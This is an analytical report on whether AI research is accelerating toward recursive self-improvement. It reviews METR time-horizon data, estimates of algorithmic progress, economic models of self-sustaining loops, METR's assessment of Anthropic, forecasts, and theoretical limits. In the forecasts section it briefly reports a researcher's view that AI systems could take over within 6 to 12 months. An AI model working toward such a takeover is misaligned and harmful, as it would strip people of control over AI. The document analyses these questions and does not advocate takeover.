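- Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

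The last figure follows METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

Progress has been faster than at least one well-informed forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the result is close to the upper end of what she thought likely.

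The intervals are wide because the older suite had few long tasks. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates. In a later analysis of modelling choices, METR (2026) added that no task was over 30 hours. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

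The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

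The data do not settle the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. METR does not try to fit an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Reinforcement learning and the speed-up since 2024

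Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year before 2024 and have grown roughly tenfold a year since. Compute alone is unlikely to explain this acceleration unless its own growth sped up to match. *METR Time Horizons* attributes most of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

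According to the post, this boost should be temporary, with slower growth returning in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a developer's compute, the developer could increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half, the next tenfold increase requires about five times as much total compute. METR's figures did not yet show a slowdown by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. The reasoning still holds, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of compute reinforcement learning now uses.

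### How fast algorithms have improved

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of this reduction from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law that allowed each unit of compute to become more useful over time, and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. But they also found that growth in physical compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

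In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind these savings. Ho's results implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. Gundlach's team removed one innovation at a time from small modern models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

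Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that with $C$ units of compute the reducible error is $C^{-0.10}$ under an old method and $C^{-0.12}$ under a new one. To match the new method, the old one needs $C^{1.2}$ units, which is $C^{0.2}$ times as much. That factor is 10 at a budget of 100,000 units and 100 at ten billion. A laboratory that kept using the new method and only bought more chips to move from the smaller budget to the larger would therefore appear to have made its algorithms ten times more efficient.

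If so, multiplying hardware by software efficiency to get effective compute wrongly treats the two as independent. A laboratory that stopped buying chips could not count on its software improving at the historical rate, because some of that improvement came from having more chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, which matters a great deal for economic models of self-improvement. The estimates differ partly because of scale and partly because of the choice of target, since a method that greatly reduces the computing power needed to match an old model may do little for a new one. They also differ in whether they count better training data as an algorithmic gain.

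The 700-fold saving for GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It averages about 2.5-fold a year, close to Ho's rate. But GPT-2 was small, and it was already a transformer, so the switch from the LSTM can't explain the saving. Better training text may account for part of it.

Some gains can also be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Once every developer has done both, further efficiency gains have to come from something else.

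### Whether training compute will keep growing

The case for a slowdown is mostly about money. If training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year and compute per dollar doubles every 20 months, as it did in the two decades to 2020, spending on the largest training runs would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year. Starting from \$1 billion today, the largest run would cost about \$200 billion in five years and \$1.7 trillion in seven. *METR Time Horizons* similarly concludes that continuing the trend after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

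This calculation describes what would have to happen, and is not evidence that growth has slowed. Investors have paid for each increase so far and might continue if the models earned enough, but no company can triple its spending every year for long.

A slowdown in compute could affect ability both directly and by slowing the search for better algorithms, because spending on compute also pays for researchers' experiments, as Parker Whitfill and colleagues point out in work with METR. In their model, horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown would delay very long horizons, in some cases by years. The model is based on a period in which compute and horizons both grew steadily, so it is hard to tell what either would have done alone. It also assumes that AI will not speed up research enough to compensate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October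 2026* (2026) examined how much AI already speeds up research at that company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most work, METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, warns in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons differ enormously between fields. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. He estimates that a robot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

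Even in software, AI work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard expected of an employee.

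In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. For an 80% chance of success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam estimates that the best benchmark horizon in September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would make OpenAI's about 12 minutes.

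The gap is probably real, but the 80% horizon exaggerates it if some tasks were impossible. If a quarter of employees' requests depended on information the AI did not have, even a perfect system would fail a quarter of the time, and its 80% horizon would be zero. Kwa makes the same point about benchmarks, where a few broken tasks would make a 99% horizon meaningless.

### Humanity's First Exam

More computation at the time of use has also produced uneven gains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the set includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People who tried one question from each group answered 91% correctly.

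The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% by this stricter measure.

They also varied how much a model reasoned before it answered. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right.

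| Type of question | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Visual | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Extra reasoning added 42 points on the mathematical questions but only 3 on the visual ones, even though the visual score still had 30 points to gain. A likely explanation is that a model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts, however carefully it reasons. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

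People showed the opposite pattern. On a larger set of questions, before the researchers removed the ones that people found hard, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms. The models therefore have different strengths and weaknesses from people, and averaging their scores would hide the difference.

The first increases in reasoning effort brought the largest gains. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8% of groups with no reasoning and in 45% with high effort, but low effort was enough to achieve more than three quarters of that improvement. Some models did almost no better with high effort than with low.

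Vision may not be a permanent weakness. Developers improved visual perception from one model to the next, even though letting an existing model think for longer had done little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 31% of the visual groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90%.

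## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

AI has improved through better software and a fast-growing supply of chips at the same time, so past progress doesn't show what would happen if a company stopped buying chips and left all its research to its own models. Economists who study self-improvement pay special attention to this case because new chip factories take years to build, while software can change in days. If progress kept speeding up without more chips or people, it would be self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

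### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes twice as fast. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

One number, $r$, describes the balance between these effects. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Let $S$ be that total and $A$ the efficiency of the software. In suitable units,

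$$A = S^r, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = A$$

To double $A$, the researchers have to multiply $S$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes $2^{1/r}/2$, or $2^{1/r-1}$, times as long.

If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes 1.35 times as long. If $r$ is 1, the research needed and the number of researchers both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If $r$ is 1.07, each doubling needs 1.91 times as much research and takes 0.96 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

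| $r$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | Time to become a million times as efficient | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | 1,100 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years | 13.4 years | 22.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |

Whether $r$ is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how much progress there is. Suppose automation lets a laboratory make the first doubling of software efficiency in five weeks instead of a year. Even with $r$ at 0.7, the software would become about 32 times as efficient in the first year, and only then would the slowdown become obvious. An explosion in Good's sense could therefore happen with $r$ below 1, although it would slow down by itself.

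With $r$ above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's speed-up argument. This also requires $r$ to stay constant forever, which is impossible. If a task needs $10^{15}$ operations today, then after 50 doublings of efficiency the program would need less than one operation. With $r$ at 1.07, the model reaches that point in year 20 and infinity in year 22.6, so the returns must have fallen by year 20. The infinity implies only that the equations stop working sometime before year 22.6, and we can't infer from it how good the software will be when they do.

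Explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency also need not mean unlimited growth in intelligence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. Such growth also means explosive growth in the number of AIs a company can run. They add in a footnote that the AIs' intelligence would also grow explosively, assuming that intelligence keeps rising without bound as effective training compute rises. That extra assumption is the claim that AI is unlimited, so the model cannot prove it.

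### Diminishing returns and the value of $r$

Thorstad's case against the singularity relies partly on diminishing returns. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If research on chips became that much less productive, he argues, we should expect research on AI to become less productive too, and a self-improving machine would face the same problem.

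Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't settle whether $r$ is below 1. When research effort grows at a steady percentage each year, total research to date eventually grows at the same rate, so we can estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort. The 18-fold increase in research effort on chips is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That gives an $r$ of about 5 in Thorstad's own example of diminishing returns. Chip progress still didn't become explosive, because people designed the chips and doubling the number of transistors didn't double the number of engineers.

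For software, the published estimates of $r$ are much closer to 1. Tadepalli collects several by Ege Erdil, Tom Davidson, Anson Ho and their co-authors:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
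| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. These figures also come from years when hardware was growing quickly. If some of the gains credited to algorithms depended on more chips, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, then a laboratory with fixed hardware should expect a lower $r$ than an estimate from its own history.

### Efficiency and capability

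The simple model treats all research work as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his model from October 2026 divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. In his model, AI progress can increase capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with each unit of compute.

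Tadepalli shows that progress can sustain itself only if AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both grow fast enough. Suppose AI becomes endlessly efficient but can do only 90% of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10%, giving those tasks ten times as much human attention as before. If extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, research output can rise at most tenfold. If it can to some extent, as in Tadepalli's baseline, the limit is about 370-fold. In both cases, output can't rise past the limit until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

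Suppose instead that AI learns to do almost everything but never gets more efficient. With a fixed number of chips, the company can run only a fixed number of automated researchers. They are spread over more and more tasks, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each condition has its own version of $r$, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. This is the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, of yearly growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (about 2.5-fold) to yearly growth in the staff of AI laboratories (about 2.4-fold). The 95% interval runs from 0.45, where each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last, to 2.52, where it takes about two thirds as long.

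Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If an AI with a two-hour horizon can do every task that takes people up to two hours, its share of the work depends on how much of the work is made up of those tasks. He estimates this from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's suite and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He credits 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

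This estimate is less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and real AI research may contain a larger share of very long projects. The estimate also assumes that the 60% figure holds for tasks far longer than any in the suite.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
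|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against quoting the 49% as the chance of an intelligence explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he thinks such noisy data can't support a precise probability. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency, which had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, is the more likely bottleneck.

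The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all his other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate produced sustained acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. He pooled four estimates of the rate. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 on his logarithmic scale, but the fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, is 0.09. That estimate may be too strict, since a laboratory with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that work best at a large scale. But if it were right, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the loop would be far from sustaining itself.

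The model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. It always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not describe fully automated research. It also does not separately account for an AI that is better than any person at choosing what to work on, which other forecasters consider a major source of acceleration.

### Whether researchers can do without experiments

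Whitfill and Wu study the experiments that Tadepalli leaves out. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same chips, the researchers might design smaller, cleverer experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start. With $\sigma$ at 2, increasing labour 100-fold while holding compute fixed raises research output about 30-fold. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the same increase in labour raises output 1.98-fold, and infinite labour could only double it.

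If $\sigma$ is above 1, automated researchers can largely replace missing compute, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress could explode only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

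The estimate of $\sigma$, 2.58, is based on the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

However, useful experiments also grew larger during those years, because researchers often need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but each experiment needs a hundred times as much of it, an experiment costs ten times more. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the same spending seemed to show companies paying ever-higher prices for experiments because they couldn't do without them. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model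 doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two models give different answers about whether an explosion is possible at all, and the data can't show which is right, even with better statistics. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the version with large experiments, because it fixes the number of experiments that each company could run.

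In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues break the overall feedback into separate effects and combine their strengths, to avoid committing to one account of how research works. Two of the economists explain in a note for METR that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in a model's abilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

The economists list several ways in which an acceleration could begin and then fizzle out. The company could run short of data, or of compute for training, experiments or running its models. The models could also become good at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. They do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and so cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft.

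### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One can check whether progress has sped up at a company that already uses AI for much of its research, instead of estimating the loop from its parts. METR tried this at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

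The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, which started in late 2025. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though they thought other factors had helped start it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

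This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and readers can't check the most important parts of it, because of Anthropic's redactions. The public figures have weaknesses of their own:

- When METR included models from all developers, the rate rose only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
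- The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers. METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain.
- Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.
- A doubling of the rate means twice as much progress only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate from Anthropic was about 1.7-fold, and that adding recent models the company uses internally raised it to 1.9. He says that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

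Even if the figure of 1.9 is exactly right, it does not show that progress can sustain itself. METR found that compute had not grown faster than before, but Anthropic still kept adding chips and people throughout the period. One year of faster progress could be a temporary boost from new tools, a lasting increase in speed, or the start of a continuing acceleration. All three would have looked much the same by October 2026.

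### Google DeepMind's steady rate

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that same month that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment.

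The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remarks to the Financial Times. Both reports use the term broadly, to include AI that only helps people build its successors.

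The remarks may reflect a real change since October, or a chief executive's wish to sound as advanced as his competitors. But they could also be consistent with the earlier report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate, and AI could be supplying the additional research. In that case AI would be a major factor in progress that was not accelerating. This would also explain how AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the trend.

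### How strong the loop is

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he thinks keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

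A simplified loop shows what his estimate would mean. Suppose that something from outside, such as a delivery of new chips, makes AI 1% better. The better AI then finds a further improvement of $f$%, which leads to another of $f^2$%, and so on. If $f$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If $f$ is 1 or more, the gains never die away, and the AI no longer needs outside help. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an $f$ of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes progress 11–25% faster for as long as the outside help continues.

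METR's central estimate is well above that. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In this simplified loop, $f$ would be about 0.4, which is at least twice what Naam's estimate implies but less than half of what self-sustaining progress would need. This figure is rough, because the loop may not have had time to take full effect. $f$ also probably rises as AI takes over more of the research, so it could go from 0.4 to above 1 within a few years.

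Ajeya Cotra thinks that METR's finding points to something much more dramatic. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her view, a twofold increase in overall progress means that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets there in steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If they used to contribute equally and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes two to three times.
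2. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the work alone has a weaker effect, and the work has to speed up by the square of the desired increase. That makes it four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers need a larger boost to keep going at the new speed. She puts it at perhaps tenfold.

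Cotra compares the boost AI gives researchers to a bubble in which they live through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close. Cotra expects the effect to compound, because better models will speed researchers up even more, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her calculation also supports the other side. If a tenfold boost to researchers only doubles the rate of progress, then researchers' work is a rather poor substitute for compute. By her own rule, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in their speed, even if new ideas were no harder to find. Progress keeps compounding only if each new model raises the boost by enough to make the next one possible, which is again the question about $r$.

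The rule of squaring assumes a $\sigma$ of exactly 1, halfway between Whitfill and Wu's rival conclusions. If extra researchers added nothing without extra experiments, speeding researchers up could not have caused the acceleration that METR measured. The measurement is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the compute bottleneck. It isn't conclusive, since AI may have helped Anthropic get more out of each experiment, or the company may have moved chips from other uses to research.

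### Forecasts since the assessment

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

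*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's internal research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

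These forecasts are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project's main new evidence is the estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, and Cotra and Mowshowitz start from the same assessment. If the true figure were 1.3 rather than METR's 1.9, which METR said would not surprise it, much of the case for the new dates would weaken.

Ege Erdil, whose work on chess supplied one of the estimates of $r$, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the same outcome more than a 50% chance and expects superintelligence in 2027. The two agree that either probability is high enough to require serious planning.

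None of these people forecasts unlimited growth. An AI that beats every expert could arrive in 2027 through a self-improvement loop with $r$ at 0.9 that later runs down, or through one with $r$ at 1.5 that later reaches a physical limit, and we could not tell which from its arrival date.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty with data they already have. Tadepalli most wants to know how quickly the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is falling at the leading laboratories, and how that rate responds to more research. A list of real research tasks would be a better basis for measuring capability than METR's test suite. Anthropic has such a list. Two of its researchers, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each, but they published only the totals.

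## Mathematical and physical limits on a self-improving system

A self-improvement loop that continued without new chips or people would still be limited by mathematics and physics. Several writers have used theorems about information, computation and proof to argue that such a loop must fail, and physicists have calculated how fast matter can compute. Most of these results are correct, but how much they restrict a real AI depends on their assumptions, which are often stronger than they look.

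### Information in a closed system

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked a futurist mailing list for a model of self-improvement in which the agents get no outside help, either in selecting the best ones or in learning how to improve. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quotes a later message in which Mahoney says the process must not use outside information that was missing at the start. By this definition, genetically engineering people for larger brains counts as self-improvement, but education and evolution do not.

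Mahoney then proved that a program of this kind gains almost no information. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that prints a given thing. Suppose a deterministic program $P_1$ receives nothing from outside and keeps replacing itself with a new version. Anyone can describe the $n$th version by giving $P_1$ and adding "run this until version $n$". The description needs only the first program, the number $n$ and a short fixed instruction, so

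$$K(P_n) \leq K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{small terms}$$

The millionth version can therefore contain only about 20 bits more than the first. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the visible universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. A closed program that produced a new version with each operation would have gained about 400 bits, enough for fifty letters of text.

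People often state the result too strongly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports Mahoney's logarithmic bound but also the claim that no machine can output a more complex machine. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample to the second claim, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendants must be more complex. As with the counting program, the added complexity is useless.

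### More useful without more information

The bound matters less than it seems to because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning method are both short, and the program's random choices can come from a deterministic generator. A description of the trained network needs little more than these and the number of games played, so by this measure the network is hardly more complex than it was before its first game, even though it went from random moves to superhuman play.

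Finzi and colleagues propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited compute can learn from data. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of on-off cells after 48 steps under three equally short rules. With the first rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly because there was little to learn. The second produced patterns that the models could not distinguish from random noise, so they learned nothing. With the third, the models improved slowly as they learned more structure. The length of a program therefore does not determine how much there is to learn from its output.

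The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives an extreme example of this. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length could, with unlimited memory and time, simulate the whole universe and every civilisation in it. The complexity of the whole simulation would still be about 500 bits. Conversely, feeding a program random bits raises its complexity, but the program learns nothing from them.

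Under this bound, a closed program can't work out what is in a letter it has not read, however long it runs. It also can't decide, for every program much longer than its own shortest description, whether that program eventually stops. But it could spend a very long time working out the consequences of what it already has, as mathematicians do with a short list of axioms.

The bound does not apply to an AI that takes in outside information by downloading data, running experiments or talking to people. Reading a one-gigabyte file can add as many as eight billion bits. Mahoney's theorem is correct for the closed systems he defined, which no AI company is trying to build.

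### Models trained on their own output

A related argument applies to language models that learn from text they wrote themselves. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the usual training goal of predicting text. Let $Q$ be the current model and $R$ its successor, which trains only on $Q$'s output. The successor's average loss is

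$$H(Q) + D(Q \,\|\, R)$$

where $H(Q)$ is how unpredictable $Q$'s output is, and $D(Q\|R)$ is a measure of how far $R$ differs from $Q$. Training can change only the second term, which is smallest when $R$ is an exact copy of $Q$. A successor that achieves this goal perfectly is no better than its predecessor.

With a limited amount of text, the successor may be worse. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the last, diversity falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ each time. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. A rare output missing from one generation's sample never comes back. Training a neural network is more complicated, but researchers have seen similar losses in real models and call them model collapse.

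Adding some real data can prevent the decline, even if its share shrinks towards zero. Suppose real data makes up half of the first successor's training mixture, a third of the next one's, then a quarter and so on. If sampling error is negligible, only a hundredth of the original difference between the model and reality remains after 99 generations. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference never falls below half its original size. The result depends on the total correction across all generations rather than the share in any one. An earlier version of the paper required an outside signal that never faded, which the current version treats as too strong a condition.

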